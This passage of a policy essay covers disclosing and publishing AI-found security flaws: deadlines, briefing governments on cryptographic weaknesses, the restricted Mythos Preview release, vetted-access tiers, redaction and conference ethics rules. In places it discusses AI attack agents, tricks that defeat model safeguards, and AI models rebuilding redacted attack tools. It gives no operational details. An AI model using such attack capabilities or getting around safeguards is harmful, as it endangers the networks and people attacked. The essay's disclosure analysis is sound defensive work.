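The deadline is a compromise. In the 1990s many researchers practised full disclosure, publishing everything at once. They complained that vendors ignored private reports, and they thought users had a right to know they were in danger. In a 2001 essay, Scott Culp of Microsoft called this "information anarchy" and said it helped people write worms. Under coordinated disclosure, researchers stay silent for a set period but still threaten to publish afterwards. The threat seems to make vendors fix flaws faster. Project Zero reported in 2020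 that vendors were fixing 97.7% of its findings within the deadline, whereas some had previously taken more than six months. However, there is no sign in the Cyentia figures that published exploits make the vendors' customers patch any faster.

### When the finding is a capability

Suppose the team finds that its agent can break into most small hospitals' networks. No single repair would stop the agent, so the team has no vendor to notify. It can still tell people who could reduce the danger, though each of them could reduce it only partly.

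The maker of a closed model can tighten its safeguards and ban abusers. The maker of an open-weight model can improve the next version but can't recall the current one. Asking researchers to withhold details, as OpenAI did with the GPT-4 agent from Illinois, may slow imitators but doesn't fix anything. A report to a model maker should say whether the model failed to refuse when it should have, which gives the maker something to fix, or whether the researchers had permission to switch the safeguards off, in which case the maker learns only how much depends on them.

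*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system for reporting flaws in AI systems, including harmful behaviour as well as security bugs. It calls for a standard report form, disclosure programmes at AI companies that protect good-faith researchers from legal action, and a centre that passes each report to everyone affected. The centre would be useful because a trick that defeats one company's safeguards often works on another's, and a researcher who tells only the first company leaves the second exposed. It would help much less with raw capability, because alerting every model maker in the world would not make small hospitals' networks any more secure. The centre could also become a target for thieves, since it would hold a collection of unrepaired ways to misuse models.

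Governments can warn the public, pay for defences and test other models for the same ability. Standards bodies decide which methods products should use, so they are the closest equivalent to a vendor when the weakness is in a method that everyone shares.

Telling more people makes a leak more likely. If a team informs 50 organisations and each has an independent 2% chance of leaking, the chance that none of them leaks is about 36%. Something like this happened with Meltdown and Spectre, two flaws in most modern processors. Researchers told the chip makers in June 2017, and the companies planned to announce the flaws on 9 January 2018. Outsiders noticed unusual changes to Linux and began to guess the reason, so the announcement came on 3 January instead.

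### HAWK, PHP and the backlog of unfixed flaws

HAWK was a candidate for a US standard for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message or published a program. It had survived two years of expert review when Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher for about 60 hours, found an attack that effectively halved the strength of its keys. Anthropic announced the attack on 28 July 2026 in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*. According to the website PostQuantum.com, HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme the next day.

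Nobody depended on HAWK yet, because the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) was still evaluating it (eSecurity Planet, *Anthropic Says Claude Found New Attacks on HAWK and Reduced-Round AES*). The public therefore needed no warning, whatever the designers were told, and withdrawing the scheme was enough to fix the problem completely. The result was also easy to check. The cryptographer Matthew Green points out in *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) that anyone given the code could run it against a weaker version of the scheme. Willison (2026) quotes Green's view that AI became good at this kind of work at close to the best possible time, since the world is replacing its older cryptography anyway. That is true of candidates like HAWK, but the older methods stay in use until the replacement is finished.

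Security researchers found two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70% of websites, during audits that used OpenAI and Google models. They reported the flaws privately. The developers released emergency fixes on 21 October, The Next Web reported, but word of the flaws had already leaked. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) describes how the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites because many people feared that attackers with AI would exploit the flaws before the fixes were in place.

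The researchers and the developers knew about the flaw first, then an unknown number of people who heard the rumour, and then everyone. Large organisations could use the rumour to protect themselves, but the owner of a small shop's website probably never heard it. By 26 October, according to SC Media UK, attacks had succeeded against a researcher's decoy servers, but nobody had reported mass exploitation. That is mildly reassuring, although five days is a short time to judge by. A team that reports a flaw this widespread should agree with the developers beforehand on what they will release if news of it leaks early.

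Anthropic keeps a public ledger of flaws that its models have found. In a critical review that Infosecurity Magazine reported in November 2026, the security firm VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that had been reported to maintainers, so about 4% were marked as fixed. The true share may be higher, since many of the reports were probably recent and a maintainer can fix a flaw without anyone updating the ledger. Mosk's study of Project Glasswing, however, found no slowdown in fixes at the suppliers of large companies. Both findings can be right, because a large company can assign more engineers to the problem, unlike a volunteer who maintains a small project in the evenings.

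### The December cryptography findings

On 5 December, in a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) announced that each company, working on its own and testing unreleased models, had discovered that some cryptographic methods now securing the internet are weaker than people had thought. The problem lies in the mathematics, so vendors can't patch it. The remedy is to replace the affected methods with post-quantum cryptography, which uses different mathematics designed to withstand future quantum computers.

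The companies told the US government first and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They named no algorithm and withheld their methods. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) covers the first official announcement, and *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) covers the British response. The most recent information is in *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post.

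| 2026 | Who knew or did what |
|---|---|
| October | Anthropic puts its AI cryptography research on hold |
| November | Google brings similar research almost to a standstill |
| 2 December | The NSA and two other US bodies announce that AI companies have disclosed discoveries affecting cryptography in use; eight technology companies back the call to replace it faster |
| 3 December | Britain's National Cyber Security Centre confirms the discovery, which it learned of through classified channels; the Financial Times names OpenAI and Anthropic |
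| 5 December | OpenAI and Anthropic confirm their role |
| 6 December | Reuters reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic paused their research at the NSA's request |

If Anthropic stopped in October because of these findings, the NSA knew about them at least a month before the public did. The pause could also have been a general precaution. Outsiders can't tell which, because the companies described their report as prompt but are not publishing the exact discovery dates.

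The process for an earlier finding that week was much more open, and readers could see who had checked the result and why the reviewers weren't alarmed. On 16 November Anthropic gave its results on lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind some of the new post-quantum standards, to several outside cryptographers in the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), whose 21 members advise researchers on disclosure. Otto (2026), in *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries*, noted that the group had not said whether it had any formal authority. Anthropic published its findings on 30 November, and CIRG published its assessment the same day. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) concluded that the attack would take vastly more computation than known attacks, and advised everyone to keep adopting the new standards.

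Even so, rumours spread during the two weeks of silence. Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When*, writes that people took the launch of a group meant to give calm advice as evidence of a catastrophe. She concludes that responsible communication sometimes means waiting, and wishes commentators had waited too. Commentators are unlikely to wait, so anyone planning a period of silence should expect speculation.

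The December findings led to far more speculation, because the official announcements didn't say which algorithms were affected. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) describes experts trying to work this out from the NSA's guidance and from private sources. Several suspected elliptic-curve cryptography, which secures much of the web. The chief executive of Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company that had received a briefing, advised people to assume that RSA, another widely used method, was affected too. NIST, which is responsible for the civilian standards, published one short statement that named no algorithm.

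Other disclosures have been more specific. GeekRadar's *Why 21 cryptographers put their names on a disclosure group* (2026) recalls that NIST retired an older method called SHA-1 in 2022. NIST named the method and its replacements, and set a target date at the end of 2030. But researchers had published attacks on SHA-1 years earlier, so NIST had no secret to protect. Project Zero's practice is a closer comparison. Since July 2025, it has announced the affected product and the date the deadline expires within about a week of reporting a flaw, without giving technical details.

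The companies had a better reason to withhold the algorithm's name than a software vendor would have to withhold a product's. A web browser has millions of lines of code, so knowing that there is a flaw somewhere in it is little help to an attacker. An algorithm is short and public, so a skilled mathematician who learns that it has a weakness knows where to spend the next six months. Withholding the name helps less once experts have publicly guessed it. A hostile intelligence service then has the same short list as everyone else, but engineers deciding which systems to replace first still have no official confirmation.

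### Are the usual deadlines too long?

The argument for shorter deadlines is that AI helps attackers find the same flaw while the vendor is still fixing it. Rediscovery used to be rare in at least some collections of flaws. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017) estimated that, within a year, outsiders found about 5.7% of the flaws in a private stock of more than 200 exploits. At that rate, the chance that someone else finds a given flaw during a 90-day silence is about 1.5%. If AI raised the yearly figure to 60%, the chance over 90 days would be about 20%, and a 30-day deadline would reduce it to about 7%.

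The 60% is invented, but recent events suggest the old figure is too low. Two laboratories found weaknesses in deployed cryptography within months of each other, although they haven't said whether the weaknesses were the same. Anyone with a subscription might also find a flaw that one team found with a publicly available model.

A shorter deadline helps only if the vendor can meet it. Suppose a volunteer project can fix five flaws a month and receives 40 AI-generated reports at once. After 90 days it has fixed 15, and under the usual rule the finder may publish the other 25. With a 30-day limit, the finder could publish 35 unfixed flaws. The finder would do more good by sending the most serious reports first, each with a tested fix.

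Vendors also can't control how quickly customers install a fix, and AI has probably made more difference here. Project Zero keeps the details private for 30 days after a fix, but an expert can work out the flaw from the fix itself. AI models can now do this too, as Claude Mythos Preview did with Firefox's patches, so the 30 days protect users less than they used to. Automatic updates would help users who are slow to install fixes more than changing the publication date, which won't help much because attackers work from the patch rather than the paper.

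Replacing cryptographic methods can take years, so a deadline for disclosing an attack on them should not be set in days. Anthropic and OpenAI have brought forward the replacement of their own methods from several years away to the first half of 2027. Matishak and Martin report that US government agencies have until 2035 to finish replacing theirs, with earlier dates for the most important systems. Under a 90-day rule, the laboratories would have had to publish an attack years before most organisations could defend themselves.

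The claim is true of some flaws and badly wrong about others. A finder can often tell which by running a public model on the same software ten times. If eight of the runs find the flaw, attackers have probably found it too, and something close to Project Zero's seven-day limit makes sense, along with any stopgap users can apply. If only an unreleased model can find it, the finder has longer, perhaps until open-weight models catch up. Even that is less time than it takes to replace a cryptographic standard.

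### Is it fair to tell one government first?

Somebody has to be told first, and a head start can be fair to everyone else if the recipient uses it to protect them and it lasts no longer than necessary. The US government was a reasonable choice on practical grounds. Both companies are American, the NSA employs enough mathematicians to check the result, and the government can put pressure on suppliers whose products are used worldwide. Ollie Whitehouse, the British centre's chief technology officer, told reporters that about 70% of UK internet traffic already has post-quantum protection, and that people with automatic updates will get the improvement without doing anything. Users in other countries, such as a hospital in Kenya, benefit in the same way if they use the same browsers.

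Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, went further on a podcast, saying that the government was right to take the decision about "who sees what when" for itself. That may settle the matter under American law, but it is less persuasive as an answer to the billions of people outside the United States who rely on the same algorithms and have no vote there.

The choice of agency is harder to defend. The NSA protects American systems, but it also breaks other people's codes, and it can exploit a weakness for as long as others don't know about it. A software vendor usually has no such conflict of interest. In this case the NSA told the public within weeks or months and called for replacing the weak methods, which is decent evidence that it put defence first. Soghoian doubts that the NSA can be relied on to do this. He thinks the US process for deciding whether to reveal flaws found by the government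 is tilted towards secrecy, and it probably doesn't cover attacks on the mathematics of cryptography. He wants people from outside the intelligence agencies to take part in any decision to keep such a weakness secret.

Since 2021, China has required vendors to report flaws in their products to its industry ministry within 48 hours. *Sleight of Hand* (Cary and Del Rosso, 2023) traced how these reports can reach the Ministry of State Security, which runs hacking operations abroad. According to Reuters, the NSA is considering requiring a "first look" at significant findings from AI code-breaking, and security clearances for people who do such work. Reuters could not establish whether these would become formal rules. The American proposal is narrower than the Chinese law, but it is open to the same objection, that it would give spies a head start.

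A pause at the NSA's request also stops the companies from finding weaknesses that others may be looking for. *NSA AI cryptography curbs* (Constantin, 2026) cites an Axios report that the laboratories had told the NSA they could plausibly break encryption, so the agency's caution is understandable. But the joint statement itself cites the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's warning that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. A short pause while governments and suppliers prepare seems reasonable, but an indefinite one seems much less so.

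The order of notice also favoured some private companies. Cloudflare had a briefing, and the eight companies that backed the NSA on 2 December presumably knew something beforehand. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that Bitcoin plunged that week while cybersecurity shares soared, so early knowledge was worth a lot of money. Large suppliers need advance notice to prepare fixes for their customers, but they should have to promise not to trade on it.

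People with older equipment and no automatic updates have the strongest complaint, along with governments outside the NSA's circle of close partners, which may have had to rely on the same vague announcement as everyone else. The laboratories could have treated both groups more fairly without publishing the attack. They could have briefed NIST and its foreign counterparts at the same time as the NSA, asked independent cryptographers to check the result, as Anthropic did in November, and announced a date by which they would name the affected algorithms. They can still announce that date, and once the replacement is far enough along, they can publish the dates of discovery so that outsiders can judge how long the US government had the information to itself.

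## Deciding how much to publish

Once the people who can fix a problem know about it, the researchers still have to decide what everyone else may read. Besides publishing everything or nothing, they can redact the work, offer vetted access to it, or do both. Redaction means leaving out details that would help someone rebuild the system. Vetted access means giving code, data or a model only to applicants whose identity and purpose someone has checked. The Toronto team has released a redacted paper and plans to offer vetted access to the worm's code later.

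### Six degrees of release

| What the team releases | Who can check the result | Who can build defences from it | Who could misuse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything, including code and logs | Anyone with the skill and the computers | Anyone | Anyone who can run the code |
| The full paper without the code | Teams able to rebuild the system | Most security firms | Attackers able to rebuild the system |
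| A redacted paper | Experts can check the reasoning but can't rerun the experiment | People who need to understand the threat but don't need the tool | Skilled attackers who can fill the gaps |
| Code under vetted access | Approved applicants | Approved applicants and their customers | A dishonest applicant, or a thief |
| A bare announcement | Only people the team briefs | Anyone, if it names a remedy | Few people, though it tells attackers that something is there to find |
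| Nothing | Nobody outside the team | Only people the team tells privately | Insiders and thieves |

*Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (May 2026), which presents a framework for attacking AI systems, argues for releasing almost everything. It argues that defenders' interest in independently testing those systems outweighs the small uplift to attackers, because typical attackers lack the expertise to benefit much and well-funded ones could build something similar themselves. This leaves out the people in between, whom Shevlane and Dafoe expect published work to help most. The paper still withholds the text of any AI response that its checks confirmed as harmful.

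Some teams release different parts of a project on different terms. *Whetstones* (2026) describes malicious software that adapts to the defences it meets, and a detector designed to keep up with it. The researchers published the detector and kept the attack program private. They are also preparing a version of the attack generator for other scientists, with the dangerous parts removed rather than just switched off. This is sensible, because anyone who downloads a program can switch its features back on.

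Outsiders can still check some of the work in a redacted paper. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026) withholds the private targets, the exploit instructions, the patches and the raw records of each run, but releases anonymised outcomes and analyses that others can repeat. Readers can check the statistics, but they have to trust the researchers about whether each attack succeeded.

The December statement on cryptography told people to move to post-quantum methods but gave little detail and no way to check the reasons. Outsiders could do little more than interpret the wording, which CyberScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (2026) read as a strong hint that no catastrophe was imminent.

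A team that announces a finding without the details can also publish a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the full document. Once the document comes out, anyone can recompute the code and confirm that the text hasn't changed since the announcement. Anthropic published hashes in April 2026 for flaws that hadn't yet been fixed. A hash shows that the researchers had written the document by a certain date, but not that it was correct.

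Publishing nothing makes sense while a vendor prepares a fix. It is much harder to justify permanently, because someone else may make the same discovery while defenders remain unprepared.

### Which details to leave out

A team can decide what to redact by asking four questions about each detail:

- How much work would it save an attacker?
- Do defenders need it?
- Is it already public?
- How soon would someone else discover it?

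A detail that an attacker could work out in an afternoon isn't worth hiding. Details can also be more or less public. Facts scattered across ten websites may take weeks to collect, and a paper that assembles them saves an attacker those weeks. A redaction can delay attackers only until someone rediscovers the missing detail, and that delay is one of the factors in the earlier formula for the harm of a release.

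Suppose the hospital team's agent has broken into copies of seven out of ten small hospitals' networks, and the team has written a paper about it. Its answers might look like this:

| Detail | Work saved for attackers | Value to defenders | Already public? | Time until rediscovery | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate and cost | Almost none | High | No | Months | Publish |
| Common weaknesses the agent used | Little | High | Yes | None | Publish |
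| Name and version of the model | Days | High for other testers | No | Weeks | Publish |
| Signs the agent leaves in a network's records | Some | High | No | Months | Tell security firms, then publish |
| An unrepaired flaw in the booking software | Weeks | High for the vendor | No | Unknown | Withhold until hospitals have had time to install a fix |
| The agent's code | Months | Moderate | Partly | About six months | Vetted access |

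The traces the agent leaves in the network's records are the most difficult case, because defenders could use them to spot the agent and attackers could change the agent to avoid leaving them. *Whetstones* argues that publishing its detector helps defenders more, since malicious software could evade it only by behaving like ordinary software in eight respects at once. That argument is plausible for this kind of detector, but it would be much weaker for a list of suspicious file names, because an attacker could rename the files in a minute.

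Happe and colleagues want authors to name the exact models they used and to test at least two, so that readers can separate the model's contribution from that of the software around it. This is a good reason for the hospital team to name its model, even though doing so saves an attacker a few days.

Redactions shouldn't make the result look more impressive than it is. The hospital paper should still report the three networks the agent failed to break into and any help people gave it, and should mark each redaction. The team should also set a date for reconsidering each one, because the answers to the four questions change. Happe and Cito found that 57% of the papers they audited acknowledged dual use, but only 15% reported a concrete step to reduce misuse.

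### Claude Mythos Preview

The best-known restricted release is of a whole model, Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic announced it on 7 April 2026 and said that it did not plan to make the model generally available. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and browser. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that they worried most about the model's ability to turn flaws into complete, working attacks. Anthropic expected other developers to catch up and wanted defenders to repair as many flaws as they could first.

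Anthropic chose the recipients itself. Eleven organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, joined it as launch partners, and more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in free use and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. Simon Willison, a software developer who was not a partner, found the risks credible and called extra time for trusted teams "a reasonable trade-off".

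The security writer Bruce Schneier and the Toronto computer scientist David Lie were more critical. In *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (Schneier on Security, 2026), they accepted that Anthropic was trying to act responsibly but complained that the public had seen only a "highlight reel". For example, Anthropic reported that the model wrote 181 working attacks on Firefox, compared with two for its predecessor, but didn't say how often the model reported flaws that didn't exist. They also pointed out that the chosen companies make the kind of software the model was likely to know best. Medical devices and industrial equipment got less attention, although an attacker who knows that equipment well could use the model against it. Above all, they objected to a private company deciding whose systems to defend first.

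The US government soon took part in the decision too. Security Boulevard's *White House Pushes Back Against Anthropic’s Mythos Expansion* (2026) reports that it opposed a plan in April to add about 70 organisations. Access then changed repeatedly:

| 2026 | Change |
|---|---|
| 2 June | Anthropic adds about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries |
| 9 June | It releases Fable 5 to the public, a version with safeguards that divert risky requests to a weaker model, and offers existing partners Mythos 5 |
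| 12 June | The US government bars foreign nationals from both models, and Anthropic disables them for everyone |
| Late June | More than 100 US companies and agencies regain access to Mythos 5 |
| 30 June | Anthropic announces that the government has relaxed the controls, and Fable 5 returns worldwide |
| 6 October | Anthropic opens its strongest models to applicants in three tiers |
| 30 November | US public-sector security teams can use Mythos 5.2 through a government cloud service |

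The June expansion reached power, water and healthcare, which partly answered the complaint about neglected sectors. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that a successful attack on any of the new members' software could be catastrophic, and that for most of them it could affect over 100 million people. Choosing members by the potential harm of an attack is reasonable, but outsiders couldn't check how well Anthropic had done so because the company declined to name the new members, as Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) reports.

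The government's order showed that a developer may not have the final say over who gets access. Bove reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026) that officials feared hostile users would get around the safeguards. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the demonstration it had seen uncovered only minor, known flaws, which other public models could also find. Constantin found in *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* (2026) that Cisco and some other early testers kept the preview version after the order, while the European Union's cybersecurity agency lost its access.

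It is still uncertain whether the head start was worth the trouble. In June Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. By July the open-weight Kimi K3 had completed The Last Ones, as Mythos Preview had, though it rarely succeeded. So defenders had only a few months in which the strongest attack abilities were hard to get.

They used those months mainly to find flaws. Reuters' *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* (2026) reports that the project helped uncover more than 100,000 of them. Two days later, Anthropic (2026) conceded that the project had not yet reduced cyber risk enough. It had explained in June that checking, reporting and repairing flaws now takes longer than finding them. A restricted release therefore needs to give recipients help with repairs as well as access to the model.

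### Designing vetted access

The October programme is the most detailed public example of vetted access to a model with strong attack abilities. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out three tiers:

| Tier | Purpose | Limit on users | Target time for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, studying malicious software, confirming flaws | None by default | Two days |
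| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing, writing exploits | 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Testing critical systems such as power grids | 25 | None, because Anthropic reviews each case with the US government |

Individuals can apply only for Defense Access, and must provide a government identity document and sometimes a live photograph. Organisations must confirm that they protect their accounts, because someone with a stolen login could bypass the vetting. Red Team Access also requires background checks and evidence of skill, such as a professional certificate or published work, and a company's in-house team must confirm that someone in charge of the target authorises each test. Anthropic normally keeps records of use so that it can look for abuse. Every tier forbids some uses, including extortion and the mass destruction of data.

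Matching the level of access to the work is a good idea, because most defenders don't need help writing exploits. But the programme relies on organisations to vouch for many of their own security measures, and Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion. A rejected applicant can reapply after seven days, but an independent appeal would be fairer, especially when the applicant is a critic or a competitor.

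The programme is also better suited to people who secure systems than to people who check scientific claims. Red Team Access has application routes for companies' in-house teams, testing firms and government teams. A university laboratory that wants to repeat an experiment doesn't clearly qualify for any of these routes. A programme for published research should have one for such applicants.

A university that sends an applicant an attack agent's code can't take it back, whereas Anthropic can cut off a user because it runs its models on computers it controls or can monitor. It would be safer for approved researchers to run the agent on the university's own isolated network. This takes more staff time, so the university should reserve it for the really dangerous parts.

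### A comparison from biology

DNA synthesis companies screen orders for sequences that could produce dangerous proteins. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025) tested whether freely available AI tools could redesign such proteins so that the screening software would miss them. They found the software could not reliably detect the redesigned versions. The Microsoft-led team worked with four DNA companies on patches that greatly improved detection. Microsoft says the fix went to DNA companies around the world.

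Other scientists needed the data from Microsoft's study to check it, but the same data could help someone evade screening. Some of the people Microsoft consulted wanted full openness so that others could reproduce the work, while others wanted restraint. According to Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*, the team published its paper in *Science* but placed the sensitive data and methods with the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit organisation. Researchers who want access give IBBIS their identity, affiliation and intended use, and a committee of biosecurity experts reviews the request. IBBIS sorts the material into tiers by how dangerous it is, and approved users sign an agreement before receiving it. The arrangement also allows material to be released once the risk has fallen, and another organisation to take over if IBBIS closes.

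Security researchers could copy much of this. An outside custodian has less reason than the authors to refuse access to a sceptic, and less reason than a model maker to favour a customer. Rules for eventual release and for who takes over managing access would also be useful, since a doctoral student who manages access to an attack agent may leave within a few years.

The comparison with protein design is weaker on the need for secrecy. Someone who obtains a dangerous protein design still has to order DNA, which the supplier may refuse to sell, and then make and handle the protein, whereas a working attack agent can be used almost immediately. Early restriction is therefore more important for the agent. It may also stop being useful sooner, because the protein remains toxic but a software flaw loses most of its value to attackers once it is patched.

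Advanced cyber tools also have far more legitimate users than research on DNA screening does. A small committee can assess a few biologists who want to study screening, and a manageable number of DNA companies could install the fix. Anthropic expects that hundreds of thousands of organisations and researchers will need advanced cyber tools. No expert committee could review that many applications carefully, so the biological model suits access to one team's data or code much better than access to a general-purpose AI model.

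### Objections to restriction

Restriction makes results harder to reproduce, which is a serious problem because a government may spend money because of a claim nobody has checked. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* adds that if an AI company controls access, the people testing its claims depend on it. The best response is to let some people check the results without opening access to everyone. A custodian can admit a few independent teams, and the authors can publish anonymised results for others to analyse. This only partly solves the problem, because a few approved teams will notice fewer mistakes than a whole field would.

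Restricting access also benefits well-connected groups. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations spent two months lobbying for access to Mythos Preview, and that OpenAI also vets who may use a less restricted version of its model. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) warns that such restrictions concentrate power in a few companies and US agencies, and draw attention away from repairing weak systems. It concedes that a temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos.

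When a partner repairs widely used software, such as a browser with automatic updates, people who never had access benefit too. But partners might never examine a regional bank's own software. Fair access therefore needs published criteria, a simple application and a date by which the restriction will loosen. Anthropic has moved in this direction by letting individual researchers apply. The price of input text has also fallen, from $25 per million units for Mythos Preview to $8 for Mythos 5.2.

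Secrecy can also be good publicity, because a product too dangerous to sell sounds impressive. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* compares Anthropic's launch with OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-2 in 2019. Schneier and Lie note that the security firm Aisle reproduced many of the published Mythos examples with smaller, public models. Flaws are easier to find once someone has announced where they are, so Aisle's result is weaker evidence than it sounds. A warning can also be true even if the company profits from it. Outside evidence, including the AI Security Institute's tests and Mozilla's sharp rise in security fixes, confirmed much of Anthropic's warning.

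Reviewers can discourage this kind of publicity by requiring unflattering numbers along with the impressive ones. In a later update, Anthropic explained that it could give only selected examples because full details of unrepaired flaws would endanger users. That was a good reason to withhold those details, but it doesn't apply to a false-alarm rate, which reveals nothing about any particular product. A reviewer should be suspicious of a team that publicizes only its successes.

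Redactions may also fail because an AI model can reconstruct what was removed. A model that can write exploits from patches may well be able to rebuild a missing part of an attack agent from a description of what that part does. A team can test this by asking the strongest publicly available coding models to rebuild the agent, first with the redacted paper and then without it. The test should run on an isolated network because the models may succeed. If they succeed six times in ten with the paper and never without it, the team should cut more. If they still succeed five times in ten without it, the paper adds little, and further cuts would mostly inconvenience scientists.

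Such a test is valid only until a stronger model comes out, and teams can't recall a paper once it is published. They should therefore leave a margin for the models they expect over the next year. They should also rely on redaction more for private facts, such as the names of vulnerable organisations, than for an agent's design, because a model may reinvent the design but can't work out the names through coding skill.

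## Who should carry out the review and what they should require

A team that redacts its own paper is judging its own work, and so is a laboratory that decides its own containment is good enough. At least six kinds of reviewer could check them:

| Reviewer | When it acts | What it knows | What it can stop | Whom it answers to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference | After the work is finished | The paper and whatever code the authors share | Publication at that conference | Other researchers |
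| University ethics board | Before the work, if the study has human subjects | The research plan, often without the expertise to judge it | The experiment | The university and federal regulators |
| Funder | Before it pays | The proposal | The money | Donors or taxpayers |
| Company committee | At any point | More than anyone else | Anything the company does | The company's management |
| Outside evaluator | Usually just before a release or after an accident | What the company lets it see | Usually nothing, though it can publish | Its own funders |
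| Government | At any point, though often late | Classified information and what companies report | Almost anything the law allows, within its borders | Voters and courts |

A company committee can act fastest, but its members work for the people who want the result. Conference reviewers are more independent but would learn of the hospital team's attack agent only after it already worked.

### What the main security conferences require

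Four conferences publish much of the leading academic research on computer security, and an academic's career can depend on getting papers into them. The conferences' rules therefore influence even projects that no ethics board reviews.

USENIX has the most detailed rules. Every paper submitted to its 2026 security symposium needed an appendix on ethics, and the chairs could reject a paper without review if the appendix was missing or inadequate. Authors normally have to list everyone the research could affect, the harms and rights violations it could cause, what they did to reduce them, and which harms remain. They must explain why they went ahead with the research and, separately, why they decided to publish it. Requiring both explanations is useful for attack agents, because a team can have good reasons to build one in an isolated laboratory but no good reason to release it.

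Under the same guidelines, two common excuses, ethics board approval and an earlier study's use of the same procedure, are not enough to justify an experiment. Precedent is not enough because an experiment that was acceptable once may not be acceptable now. The AI Security Institute defended its open internet access on the grounds that other evaluators did the same, which would be inadequate under these guidelines. The guidelines also call it unethical to foresee a harm, go ahead anyway, and then write up advice on how others might avoid it.

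The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy also required an ethics section in every 2026 paper, but authors could simply write "None". Its rules for 2027 are better. The conference now encourages authors who write "None" to explain how they reached that conclusion. Under the same rules, authors who develop new tools, including new modes of attack, should discuss in detail whether and how someone could use them for harm. Authors who experiment on other people's live systems should describe how they limited the disruption, which includes wasting employees' time and upsetting or confusing a system's operators. This last rule would plausibly have covered the work on flawed Linux patches that the same conference accepted as a paper in 2020.

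ACM CCS's *Call for Papers* requires an ethics appendix only for papers with potential ethical concerns, but authors who are in doubt should include one. It refers them to the USENIX policy for details. The NDSS Symposium makes the ethics section optional, but authors must still anticipate and address the harms of both conducting and publishing their research. It kept this wording for 2027.

| 2026 conference | Ethics section | Newly found flaws | Code and data |
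|---|---|---|---|
| USENIX | Every paper | Report at once, unless there are convincing reasons to wait | Share at submission, or explain why not |
| IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy | Every paper, though it may say "None" | Report before the deadline for replying to reviewers | Encouraged |
| ACM CCS | Papers with potential concerns | Follows the USENIX policy | Share within three days of submission, or explain why not |
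| NDSS Symposium | Optional | Report serious flaws, or at least discuss a plan to | Encouraged after acceptance |

The rules on sharing code can conflict with the rules on ethics. If authors give USENIX their code at submission, USENIX will accept the paper only if the code stays publicly available. A team that hands over an attack agent to satisfy the reviewers could therefore commit itself to keeping the agent public. Authors may withhold a method of attack until defences are in place, but they have to explain this in the paper. As a sensible compromise, ACM CCS suggests giving reviewers a partial or redacted version that still lets them assess the method.

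All four conferences act after the experiment, and none of them can keep a finished agent from the public. In its second round for 2026, USENIX took 98 days to decide on papers, from 5 February to 14 May, and authors could post theirs online in the meantime. A rejected team can also submit its paper elsewhere. The rules probably help most earlier, when a doctoral student planning a project reads them and realises that someone will ask these questions.

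*Reflection, Education, Consistency* (Hantke, Mrowczynski and colleagues, 2026) draws on 99 calls for papers from these conferences and interviews with 20 researchers, half of them senior, most of whom had chaired programme or ethics committees. Three of the four conferences have an ethics committee, which usually looks only at papers that an ordinary reviewer has flagged. It can recommend rejection, but the programme chairs decide. Some interviewees worried that technically minded reviewers miss ethical problems, and one suggested also checking unflagged papers at random. A committee that checked one unflagged paper in ten would still miss about nine in ten of the problems among them, so random checks are more useful for estimating how much reviewers miss than for catching it.

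Another interviewee had seen one of the four conferences reject a paper on ethical grounds and another accept it. The reviewers are also colleagues and competitors of the people whose papers they judge. Nicolas Papernot, who led the Toronto worm project, is on the 2027 committee of the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, as he was in 2026. The conference excludes members from judging papers where they have a conflict of interest, but almost everyone qualified to judge attack agents still shares the field's assumptions about what is normal.

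### What 54 papers on attack agents reported

The audit by Happe and Cito gives the best picture of what researchers reported before these rules had much effect. They included papers whose main contribution was an attack agent and that described a trial of it. They excluded benchmarks, capability evaluations, chatbots that only give advice, and programs that only write exploits. On 8 June 2026, they searched Scopus, a database of academic publications, and found 215 papers, of which 35 qualified. Because much of this research appears only as preprints, they also screened another 186 papers that cited two early and influential studies, and added 19 of them.

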